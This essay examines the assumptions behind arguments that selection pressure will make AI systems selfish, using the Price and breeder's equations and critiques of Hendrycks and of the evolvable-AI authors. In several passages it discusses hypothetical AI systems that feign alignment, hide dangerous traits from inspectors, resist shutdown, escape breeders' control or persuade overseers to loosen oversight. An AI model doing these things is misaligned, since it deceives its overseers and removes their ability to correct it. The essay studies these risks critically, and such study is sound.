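# What selection arguments must assume before they predict anything about AI

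## How selection works and what its equations leave open

Natural selection is the process by which a trait becomes more or less common in a population because individuals with it survive and reproduce at a different rate from those without it. Charles Darwin proposed it in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings. The reasoning is not limited to living things, and people have since applied it to firms, religions, technologies and scientific theories.

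Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence apply the theory of natural selection to AI systems. Proponents reason that because companies constantly copy, retrain and replace these systems, and some spread further than others, the systems in use will increasingly be those with traits that help them spread. Those traits may include selfishness, meaning behaviour that increases a system's own spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. This is a selection argument, which predicts a population's traits based on which variants survive or get copied most. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for example, rests such an argument on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. The conditions are easy to meet, but working out how much follows from meeting them requires some of the theory, including two short equations.

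### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). A variant's fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies it leaves, relative to the others. Finally, parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations, which Lewontin shortens to "fitness is heritable".

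The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a herd of deer, which illustrates all three conditions. Some deer run faster than others, which is variation. The fast ones escape predators more often and so leave more fawns, which is differential fitness. Their fawns tend to be faster than other fawns, which is inheritance. Over the generations, the herd's average speed rises. If any one of these conditions were missing, the average would stay the same. For instance, if speed depended entirely on where a deer grazed when young, fast parents would still leave more fawns, but those fawns would be no faster than others.

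In a 1980 essay, Lewontin changed the inheritance condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait more than they resemble unrelated individuals. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) explained that this version is better because selection can change a population even when reproductive success is not inherited. Suppose that height is heritable and that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in a single generation. The next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's reproduction from then on.

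The conditions are famous because they require so little. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also cited an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a copying enzyme, the building blocks of RNA and a single RNA molecule in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants took over. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 40,000 to one after an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and neither gained on the other.

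If loose molecules can meet the conditions for selection, AI systems surely can. But the conditions don't determine which variant gains or by how much. In the RNA example, that depended entirely on what was in the tube.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that keeps exact accounts of such changes. It needs an ancestral population, a descendant population, and a record of who came from whom. Number the ancestors with $i$ and define:

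- $z_i$, the value of the trait in ancestor $i$ (running speed, say; for a trait that is simply present or absent, 1 or 0);
- $\bar z$, the average of $z_i$ over all ancestors, and $\Delta\bar z$, the difference between the descendants' average and the ancestors';
- $W_i$, the number of offspring or copies that $i$ leaves, and $\bar W$, the average of that number;
- $w_i = W_i/\bar W$, the relative fitness that $i$ in fact achieved;
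- $\Delta z_i$, the average trait value among $i$'s own offspring minus $z_i$.

Then

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i).$$

Cov, the covariance, is the selection term. It is positive when ancestors with a high trait value tend to leave more successors. E is an average over all ancestors, and $\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$ is the transmission term. It measures how far successors differ from the ancestors they were copied from, with more weight on ancestors that left more successors.

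Suppose 20 of 100 AI deployments have some trait. The 20 carriers leave 1.5 copies each on average, and the other 80 leave one each. Carriers therefore produce 30 of the 110 copies, and $\bar W$ is 1.1. If every copy keeps the trait of its original, the share of carriers rises from 20% to 30/110, or 27.3%. In the equation, carriers have a relative fitness of 1.5/1.1 = 1.36, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.36 − 0.2 = 0.073, and the transmission term is zero.

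If the companies retrain the copies before using them, and retraining removes the trait from half of the carriers' copies, the selection term stays the same. The transmission term becomes 0.2 × 1.36 × (−0.5) = −0.136, and the two terms add up to −0.064. The trait's share falls to 13.6%, or 15 of the 110 copies.

| Carriers' copies that lose the trait | Selection term (points) | Transmission term (points) | New share |
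|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | +7.3 | 0 | 27.3% |
| 8 of 30 | +7.3 | −7.3 | 20.0% |
| 15 of 30 | +7.3 | −13.6 | 13.6% |

In every row of the table, systems with the trait are copied 50% more than the others. Selection therefore favours the trait each time, but that alone does not determine whether the trait becomes more or less common, let alone by how much.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders had a more practical formula decades before Price:

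$$R = h^2 S.$$

$R$ is the response, the change in the average from parents to offspring. $S$, the selection differential, is the average of the parents that breed (weighted by number of offspring) minus the average of the whole parental population, and it equals Price's selection term. $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of variation in a trait that passes on to successors. In biology this is the additive genetic share, the part that comes from gene effects that add up. Where there are no genes, the slope of a line fitted to offspring values plotted against parental values can be used instead. If a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, the farmer breeds only from animals that average 5 kg, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs should average 4.3 kg as adults.

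This equation lets the farmer predict roughly how a trait will respond to selection before any lamb is born. The farmer can estimate heritability from the resemblance among relatives in earlier generations and can choose the selection differential. Because the equation multiplies these two quantities, a trait with no heritability will not respond, however hard the farmer selects.

The breeder's equation's forecast depends on assumptions that Price's equation does not need. Queller (2017) derived the breeder's equation from Price's in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* and stated these assumptions. The heritable part of the trait must affect reproduction only through the trait, and linearly. After heritability accounts for imperfect resemblance between parents and offspring, the rest of the transmission term must be small enough to ignore.

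The case in which retraining removes the trait from half the carriers' copies badly violates that last assumption. Half the copies of carriers have the trait and no copies of non-carriers do, so heritability, measured as a slope, is 0.5. The breeder's equation therefore predicts a rise of 0.5 × 7.3 = 3.6 points, but the trait's share actually falls by 6.4. The ten-point gap arises because retraining removes the trait from half the copies of 20 deployments in every 100 and never adds it. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, give a longer formula with a separate term for the average effect of such changes. It reduces to the breeder's equation only if that term is zero and no hidden common cause links reproduction with what offspring are like. If retraining also added the trait to 10 of the 80 copies from non-carriers, the gains and losses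 would average out, and the breeder's equation would correctly predict a rise of 2.7 points. Copying errors can therefore reverse the effect of selection, rather than just slow it, when they run mostly in one direction.

### Why an identity is not a forecast

Price's equation is not open to this mistake, because it assumes almost nothing. It is an identity, so its two sides are equal by definition for any data, much as the change in a bank balance equals deposits minus withdrawals. For the same reason, nobody can forecast with it alone. Okasha and Otsuka note that the right-hand side redescribes the left, and that one cannot calculate it before observing the outcome. In the example, we learn that retraining removes the trait from half the copies by looking at the retrained copies, and by then we can count the new share directly.

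To say anything about the next round, a forecaster has to measure the terms and then assume that they will stay put. If carriers go on leaving 1.5 copies to everyone else's one, and no copy loses the trait, the share climbs from 27.3% to 36%, then to 46%, and passes 93% after ten rounds. But an advantage often shrinks as the trait spreads. Queller gives the case of the sex ratio: when there are too many females, mothers who produce sons do well, and the more sons they produce the less well the next ones do. The breeder's equation has the same limitation. Queller recommends it for short-term prediction and warns that one generally cannot run it generation after generation, since the effects of genes shift as the population changes. (Its forecasts for wild populations have often failed.)

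Carriers of a trait may be copied more even if the trait isn't the reason. Perhaps all 20 belong to one company with a large sales force. If the company then sells a version without the trait, that version will have the same advantage. Okasha and Otsuka argue that the terms of the equation have a causal meaning only relative to a causal model. In the simplest such model, the parent's trait influences both how much the parent reproduces and what its offspring are like, and nothing else links the two. Prediction requires assuming both that this structure holds and that it stays the same while the population changes. These assumptions may well be true in a given case, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the equation.

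Even when the causes are known, the two terms do not cleanly separate how much each cause contributed. Without selection, every deployment in the example would leave 1.1 copies, half of the carriers' copies would lose the trait, and the carriers' share would end at 10%. With selection it ended at 13.6%, so selection made a difference of +3.6 points. With selection but without the loss, it would end at 27.3%, so the loss made a difference of −13.6 points. These differences sum to −10 points, but the share actually changed by −6.4. The differences overlap because the extra copies that carriers leave can also lose the trait. The comparison is also valid only if being copied more does not change the traits of the copies. Okasha and Otsuka consider that assumption realistic in biology. It seems less realistic for AI, since a company might retrain a system more heavily because it sells.

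### Populations that meet the conditions and do not evolve

Lewontin later called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". In the middle row of the table above, there is variation, copies resemble their originals, and carriers leave more copies, but the share stays at 20%, so the conditions are not sufficient. Godfrey-Smith collected several cases like this.

In one example, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, twelve individuals have wealth of 2, 1.67 or 1.33, four at each level. Richer individuals leave more offspring (two of the richest leave two each, and two of the poorest leave none), and heritability, measured as a slope, is 0.74. But some offspring are poorer than their parents and none are richer, so the new generation again has four at each level. As with the retrained deployments, inheritance shifts the trait in one direction, and here the shift exactly cancels the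 effect of selection.

In another case, inheritance has no such general drift. Six individuals reproduce asexually, three short and three tall. Each short one leaves one short offspring. Two of the tall ones leave one tall offspring each, and the third leaves seven, four tall and three short. Tall individuals leave more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average. Yet half the population is tall both before and after reproduction, because the individual responsible for nearly all of the reproductive advantage passes height on badly. Heritability measured over the whole population does not show this, which is a good reason to ask how faithfully the most copied variants pass on a trait rather than how faithfully variants do so in general.

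Selection can also keep a population from changing. If medium height is best and medium individuals carry one "tall" and one "short" gene variant, they will keep producing some tall and some short offspring, which selection keeps removing. The population will look the same every generation, even if fitness differences are large and height is heritable.

Godfrey-Smith concedes that several of these cases need an exact cancellation, though the balance in the case of medium height is stable and doesn't depend on coincidence. But a forecast that a trait will spread can fail without an exact cancellation. A trait at 20% with a 50% copying advantage declines whenever more than about 27% of its carriers' copies lose it. Godfrey-Smith's repaired recipe, for populations with separate generations, adds conditions that the originals lacked. It requires that the trait vary, that it covary with the number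 of offspring, partly because of what the trait does, and that the variation be heritable "without directional bias". Each addition has to be checked in the particular population.

### From marginal to paradigm cases

Godfrey-Smith later replaced the single yes-or-no test with a graded scale in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Paradigm Darwinian populations can evolve complex new structures, minimal ones satisfy something like Lewontin's conditions, and marginal ones only partly resemble the rest. O'Connor's review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2012), lists the five properties that place a population on the scale: how faithfully traits are inherited, how much variation there is, how much individuals compete over reproduction, how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness),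 and how much reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic character rather than on luck or location.

Daniel Dennett explained what goes wrong at the low end in a symposium on the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). With low fidelity, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. If success hardly depends on intrinsic character, the result is drift, meaning change by accident. On a very rugged fitness landscape, the population gets stuck because there is no path of small improvements to climb.

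A population can also become less Darwinian, a process Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". Cells in an animal's body vary, divide and pass on their features, much as their free-living ancestors did. But whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends mostly on whether it is in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, and hardly at all on how well it functions. Cancer occurs when competition between the cells returns. So a larger organisation can suppress most of the evolution among its parts even though they still vary, pass on their features and reproduce at different rates.

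O'Connor doubts that anyone could place a population on the scale, because a landscape that is half flat and half rugged may have the same average smoothness as one that is moderately bumpy throughout, and selection will go differently on the two. Godfrey-Smith replies that the scale is a heuristic and that rough scores of high and low may be all one can get. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* treats competition as inessential, while *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. The two positions are compatible if Lewontin was describing the minimum conditions. The bacteria in surplus broth do evolve, but they are poor evidence about what populations near the top of the scale can do.

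### Elimination and cumulative selection

If a disease kills many individuals of type B and few of type A, and nobody reproduces in the meantime, type A becomes a larger share of the population. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and considers it part of evolution by natural selection, but not enough by itself. Culling can change the makeup of a population a lot, but it adds no new individuals.

Differences in survival can change a population's makeup even when offspring do not resemble their parents. In *How to Read 'Heritability' in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, Bourrat (2014) simulated 5,000 individuals, half of type A and half of type B. In each time step, 70% of the A's and 30% of the B's survived, and each survivor then produced one offspring with an equal chance of being A or B. Type A rose from 50% to about 62% within a few steps because surviving A's stayed in the population.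 It then levelled off because random inheritance offset any further gains from survival. Bourrat concludes that heritability should cover persistence as well as reproduction.

Cumulative selection is selection repeated over many generations, each building on the last. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's later textbook on the philosophy of biology, explains why the repetition matters. An eye needs many genes. Suppose a genetic background has everything an eye requires except one last mutation, which occurs once in a million births. If ten individuals with that background are born each generation, the eye will probably not appear for a very long time. If selection has already made the background common because it was useful in some other way, and ten million individuals with it are born each generation, the mutation will occur in about ten of them. Selection doesn't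 produce the mutation, but it increases the number of births in which the mutation would complete an eye. Empedocles and Lucretius both imagined an early age in which creatures formed at random and the monsters died out. According to the chapter, their theories could not explain new structures because the survivors never became the starting point for another round.

The same distinction applies to selection arguments about AI. A company that trains ten candidate models, tests them and releases the best has eliminated nine, and the released model can have no trait that was missing from all ten. An argument that an existing disposition will become more common may need only this kind of elimination, provided that models with the disposition are copied sufficiently more than models without it. An argument that AI systems will evolve elaborate means of spreading themselves, which no system has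 today, must assume that the winners of each round supply the starting material for the next, over many rounds, and that copying is faithful enough to preserve earlier gains.

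## The selection arguments about AI and the premises they need

People have applied Darwin's theory to machines almost since he published it. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in June 1863 by The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern and predicted that machines would one day rule the world. He expected them to gain this power by being useful to people, not by being ruthless. Among machines, he wrote, usefulness to people plays the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He predicted that the machines would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition. He thought they would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since they would need people to build, feed and repair them, but he still recommended destroying them all.

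Later writers reached darker predictions by changing what does the selecting. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a civilisation that spreads from star to star by launching "seeds", craft that land, grow a colony and launch more seeds. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, spells out the assumptions:

1. Colonists differ in what they value, or their values can change.
2. Colonies have enough autonomy to act on those differences.
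3. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them.
4. The process runs long enough for selection to settle who is in front.
5. Therefore the colonists at the leading edge travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

Let $G$ be the expected number of a colony's seeds that reach the next colony site, at distance $x$, after a time $T$. If $G$ is above 1 at the front, colonies there more than replace themselves on average. A variant that launches slightly earlier, or aims slightly further, leaves fewer descendants but pulls ahead, and its descendants become the new front. This continues until $G$ falls to 1. The behaviour left at the front is therefore whatever maximises $x/T$ while keeping $G \geq 1$, and on average only one seed from each colony there survives to found another. This is a precise prediction about speed at the frontier, but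 it leaves further aims open, because colonists with quite different ambitions could all travel that fast first and pursue those ambitions later.

Selection arguments also assume that nobody is in charge. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that biologists can reason from selection because genes, creatures and tribes coordinate only locally, and that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

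In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a world of uploads, computer emulations of human brains that can copy themselves almost at once. Uploads that outsource arithmetic, language and finally decision-making to specialised modules outcompete those that do these things themselves, until perhaps no conscious being remains. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but work. Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against assuming that the future will reward such minds, but argues that if it does, the only escape is for a single world-level authority to change what gets rewarded.

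### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, drops most of that caution. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. AI agents will vary, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others.
2. Wherever those three conditions hold, natural selection acts.
3. Competition between companies and between states will weaken the safety measures that people use to steer the outcome, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
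4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it produces altruism will not hold between AIs and humans.
5. Therefore the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.
6. Selfish agents more intelligent than people could take control of the future away from them.

The three conditions need little defence. Companies, armies and individuals will want different agents for different jobs. Developers build new systems by adjusting old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. That is enough for Hendrycks, who asks only for some similarity between one generation and the next. Some systems sell well, and rivals imitate them.

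Premise 3 rests on a story about delegation. In it, firms give tasks to AI because it is cheaper than people, stop checking its work after months without a mistake, then give it larger and vaguer tasks, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose to those that don't. Hendrycks sees the same pattern in the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was stronger and more general, but much harder to understand. Large language models then showed abilities that their developers had neither intended nor foreseen. This history supports a claim about competition, but a narrower one than premise 3. Developers gave up transparency to gain performance, and doing so did not take away their power to decide which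 systems to copy.

Hendrycks supports premise 4 with examples of animals and imagined AI systems. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise, because animals that behave this way have more surviving young. Now suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies adopt it. Similarly, if one system is simple to switch off and another has become part of a firm's daily operations, the firm is more likely to switch off the simple one. Hendrycks argues separately that kinship, reciprocity and the other known mechanisms behind altruism would lead AIs to favour one another over people.

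Two further claims imply that the process would be fast and hard to reverse. The first is that software copies so quickly that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. The second is that selfish AIs would persuade their overseers to loosen control, which would leave even more of the outcome to selection.

The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises. In premise 3, selection "may be" a dominant force, but by the end of the paper, AIs "will likely be selfish". Unless something else makes dominance probable, the premises show only that the most influential AIs may be selfish. Hendrycks states this weaker conclusion in one place, where he writes that evolutionary forces "could cause" selfish tendencies, and it does follow from the premises.

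Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to include behaviour that doesn't always come at others' expense. His examples include an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, one so charming that its users would protest at losing it, and one that automates a task and leaves people without jobs. If selfishness meant only behaviour that helps a system spread, premise 4 would be true by definition, because selection favours such behaviour in any population. The premise is informative only if it adds that the behaviour harms someone. Whether the things that help AI systems spread also harm people depends on customers, companies and laws, so examples from lions and cuckoos can't settle it.

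### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related argument in the journal PNAS about what they call evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract lists developments that push AI in this direction. Engineers already use evolutionary search to find better prompts and models. Learning rules can improve themselves, agents can reward and deploy themselves, and AI writes code for robots and other software.

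Put together from the abstract and from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the argument has five steps:

1. AI systems that replicate, vary and pass on their variations may soon exist.
2. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and so can shape which traits spread.
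3. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody directs, and selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.
4. Imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, and breeding AI for intelligence makes escape easier, so a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem scenario.
5. Therefore evolvable AI threatens people unless they keep complete control over its replication.

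Biology supports premise 3, as do decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, where these behaviours appear even in very simple systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that AI systems and people draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert some that people need to survive. It need not be clever to do so. Because the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, they expect that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human abilities.

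Müller and his co-authors make a narrower claim than Hendrycks. He describes nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection already, and expects it to produce selfishness. They predict selfish replicators for the ecosystem scenario and accept, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports, that AI is less likely to pose catastrophic risks while people keep a breeder's control over it. Within the ecosystem scenario, their claim is at least as strong as his, because they write that selfish replication "reliably" has these results, while he writes that selection tends to produce selfishness.

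So a lot depends on premise 4, the route from one scenario to the other. The biological comparison is with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. To see what this comparison assumes, suppose there are 100 AI systems, 20 of which have a dangerous trait that makes people copy them 50% more than the rest. Before each round of copying, inspectors find and block half of the systems with the trait. If they catch a random half every time, systems with the trait produce an average of 0.75 copies each, compared with one for each of the other systems. The trait's share falls from 20% to 15.8%, then 12.3%, then 9.5% over three rounds.

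Suppose instead that ten of the 20 conceal the trait and pass the concealment on to their copies. Inspectors catch all of the open carriers and none of the hidden ones. The share still falls from 20% to 15.8% in the first round, so one round of results isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. But all the remaining carriers are hidden, so the share climbs to 22% and then to almost 30%. Imperfect control can work well if luck decides which systems slip through. If systems differ in how well they evade control and pass that difference on, it fails in the way that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. Their warning is therefore also a selection argument, with evasion as the trait, and it needs its own evidence that evasion varies and is inherited.

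### What the three conditions leave open

In an appendix, Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet the three conditions, including organisms, scientific theories, languages, political parties, musical genres and AI agents. He says which variants of each kind do well, and half of his entries are enough to show the problem.

| What evolves | Variants that do well, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|
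| Memes (units of culture that people pass on) | The catchier, more useful or more adaptive |
| Legal systems | The fairer and more efficient |
| Car designs | The more reliable or economical, with regulation also playing a part |
| Computer programs | The faster, more efficient or easier to use |
| AI agents | The more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving |

All of these populations vary, retain features and differ in fitness, yet fair laws and reliable cars are not dangerous. Meeting the conditions is therefore not enough to predict danger. The rows differ in the right-hand column, which Hendrycks fills in from ordinary knowledge of what people want from a car or a legal system, without deriving any of it from the conditions. In the row for AI, customers also want accuracy and cheapness. Self-preservation is the only worrying item, and it needs a separate argument.

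The longest example in the paper, web browsers, gives a similar result. Hendrycks uses it to illustrate evolution outside biology. Chrome spread because it had features that users liked, such as pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer died out after gaining a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, even though Microsoft had prevented people from removing it. Hendrycks also gives examples of selection by human choice that went badly. People spread Nazism, and it killed millions of them. Social media companies profit from spreading ideas that harm the teenagers who pick them up. These examples show that people can suffer from the ideas they copy, so human choice doesn't guarantee a good result. Together, the cases suggest that the outcome of selection varies with the environment.

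The conditions are even easier to meet than this list suggests. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if none of its members reproduce. When more kinds of things meet the conditions, we learn less about any one of them from knowing that it does.

Hendrycks replies that not everything that evolves is dangerous. Car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without people, and most other organisms do not compete with people very strongly. AI agents may have none of these limitations, so unlike anything else now evolving, they could drive humanity's fitness to zero. This is a good reason to worry more about a bad trait in AI than about the same trait in a musical genre, but it does not show that selection will favour the trait. An AI capable of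 replacing humanity would also be just as capable of it if it had arisen without selection.

The appendix also restates Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions, which come closer to what the argument needs because they all concern a single trait, $Z$. Hendrycks refers readers to the list of ten for examples that meet these conditions. But for AI, the list shows only that agents vary in their algorithms and data, that they build on earlier versions, and that some do better than others. The stricter conditions apply to selfishness only if $Z$ is selfishness in every one of them.

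Both the intensity and the direction of selection are open questions. Hendrycks concludes that only the intensity is open, because selection is "assured given basic conditions". But if customers and regulators strongly reward obedience, more intense selection produces more obedient systems.

### Two senses of "natural selection"

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich trace this gap to a change of meaning. According to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, "natural selection" has a minimal sense, in which Lewontin's conditions are all it takes, and a narrower one, in which the selection is also blind, with no intelligent agent choosing what reproduces. Hendrycks's argument needs both:

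1. AI development is a case of natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness.
3. Therefore AI development tends to produce selfishness.

The first premise is true in the minimal sense, but the second is doubtful in that sense. The evidence for the second (the lions, the cuckoos, the parasites) comes from blind selection. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions in full, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs as well as fighting dogs, depending on what they wanted. The argument is valid only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning leaves both premises well supported.

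Hendrycks gives several reasons for ignoring the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that it has no theoretical importance within biology. He also argues that selecting against selfishness is hard because training cannot remove every form of deception, other developers may build more selfish systems that do better, and it is often too late to correct a system after release. His most interesting reason is that the people nominally in control have little choice. They select whatever keeps them competitive, so market competition determines their decisions, and he argues that calling those decisions artificial selection hides this.

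Boudry and Friederich accept the remark about biology. Whether Lewontin's conditions hold does not depend on whether selection is natural or artificial. But the kind of selection greatly affects which traits will spread, which is what Hendrycks wants to predict.

The point about competition is harder to dismiss. But even if Hendrycks is right that developers must copy whatever is most competitive, it doesn't follow that selfish systems are the most competitive. Instead of assuming that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, the argument must now assume that the AI market rewards it, and only evidence about that market can support this premise. Hendrycks may well be right about it, and his agent that is told not to get caught is a plausible example. But most of the argument's apparent strength came from the long record of selfishness in nature, which doesn't support the new premise.

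Hendrycks could also answer that an AI which understands how developers choose between systems could hide its selfishness from them, so that their choices no longer affect the trait. Boudry and Friederich object that this threatens to make the argument circular, since an AI that schemes to protect its own selfish aims must already be selfish. They also point out that selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. The circularity objection works against the claim that selection explains where selfishness first comes from, but not against the claim that selection spreads it. Selection never explains where variants come from, but if training sometimes produces a selfish system by accident, and such systems hide well enough to survive testing, selection could make them common.

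Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mostly avoid the change of meaning because their argument distinguishes breeders from ecosystems. Boudry notes this himself in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he compares their distinction to his own between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides still disagree about how safe breeding is and how near the alternative is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry maintain that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich do not equate domesticated with safe either. An army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied.

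### Six premises and what would refute them

Anyone making a selection argument for dangerous AI has to name the dangerous trait and argue that selection would favor it. Regulators need similar precision. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the contrast between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to govern by until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. The argument's six premises also need to be stated in measurable terms, and observation could show any of them to be false.

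1. *There is a defined population.* Someone has to say what counts as an individual: a trained model, a running copy, or a product that combines a model with other software. A million running copies of one model are a million individuals on one count and a single individual on another. Hendrycks's conclusion is about the "most influential" agents, who need not be the most numerous on any count. The premise fails if the choice of unit decides the answer, for instance if a trait is spreading among running copies but disappearing among models, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one count. It also fails if nobody can establish which systems descend from which.

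2. *The population varies in the dangerous trait.* General variety is not enough. Systems could differ in price, speed and speciality while all resisting shutdown equally, or all accepting it. To refute the premise, testers would run the same test on systems from many developers and find that they differ no more than a single system does from one run of the test to the next. If every system turned out equally dangerous, people would have a serious problem, but selection among those systems could not have any effect on it. New variants also have to keep appearing if selection is to build anything new. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation.

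3. *Successors inherit the trait.* Hendrycks is satisfied if a new system resembles an old one in some way, but the resemblance has to be in this trait. The premise fails if the successors of systems with the trait show it no more often than the successors of systems without it. The argument also fails if retraining removes the trait faster than copying spreads it. Inheritance must also be kept apart from redesign. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from learned improvements that later models inherit, and from search that AI agents direct themselves. If every developer adopts a training method that happens to make models deceptive, deception will spread through the new models even if deceptive models were never copied more than honest ones.

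4. *The trait helps systems spread.* The trait itself has to help, not just accompany something else that does. Among systems of similar price and ability, those with more of the trait should gain more users, more copies or more successors. If they gain no more, or fewer, the premise is false. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one product, with and without the trait.

5. *There are enough generations under steady pressure.* If systems with the trait leave 1.5 copies to everyone else's one and inheritance is perfect, the trait takes about 23 rounds to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If they leave 1.05 copies, it takes about 190. Copying a file a million times does not supply a million rounds, since there is nothing to choose between identical copies. The premise fails if whatever gave the trait its advantage changes too soon. Evidence for that would be an advantage that researchers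 measure in one set of releases and find gone, or reversed, a few releases later.

6. *No controller cancels the effect.* A company, a government or a group of them might be able to stop the trait from spreading even though it would spread if left alone. The premise fails if they find systems with the trait, block or retrain them, and bring its share down. The fall would have to last for several generations, because a trait that was learning to hide would produce the same result in the first. Someone would also have to confirm it with tests that the developers had not used to decide which systems to keep, since a hidden trait would pass the tests that selected for hiding it.

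## Selection forecasts in biology that failed, and some that held

Biologists have made selection arguments about plants, animals and people for more than a century, and in some cases someone later measured the outcome. The failed forecasts show which premises tend to be false. In several, the forecaster was at least partly right about selection but wrong about the trait.

### Animals that limit their own numbers

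In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals breed less when their numbers approach what the food supply can support. On this account, territories, pecking orders and communal displays make crowding visible, and the animals respond by breeding less. An animal that does this leaves fewer young than one that doesn't, so selection among individuals should remove the habit. Wynne-Edwards knew this, but ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that he thought selection between groups would easily outweigh it. Groups that overbred would exhaust their food and die out, and restrained groups would replace them.

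Restrained breeding can spread even when restrained animals leave fewer young than their neighbours. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, with restrained breeders making up 80% of one and 20% of the other. In both groups, restrained animals leave 10% fewer young than unrestrained ones, but animals of either type leave 50% more young in the mostly restrained group than in the other, because the food lasts. The restrained share falls from 80% to 78% in one group and from 20% to 18% in the other, but the combined share rises from 50% to 53%. If both groups instead start with 50% restrained breeders, neither group does better than the other, and the restrained share falls to 47%. The benefit to the group helps restraint spread only while the groups differ in their share of restrained breeders, and migration between groups reduces those differences.

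John Maynard Smith raised this objection to Wynne-Edwards in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964). He later told Web of Stories that selection between groups did work in his model, provided that members of a group were genetically very alike and the groups differed from one another. To get that result, he had to assume that a single pregnant female founded each group. Otherwise, selfish members exploit the altruists around them, which Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Biological Altruism*). Lecture notes from the University of Utah add that individuals are replaced every generation while groups often last for many, which makes selection among groups slow as well as weak.

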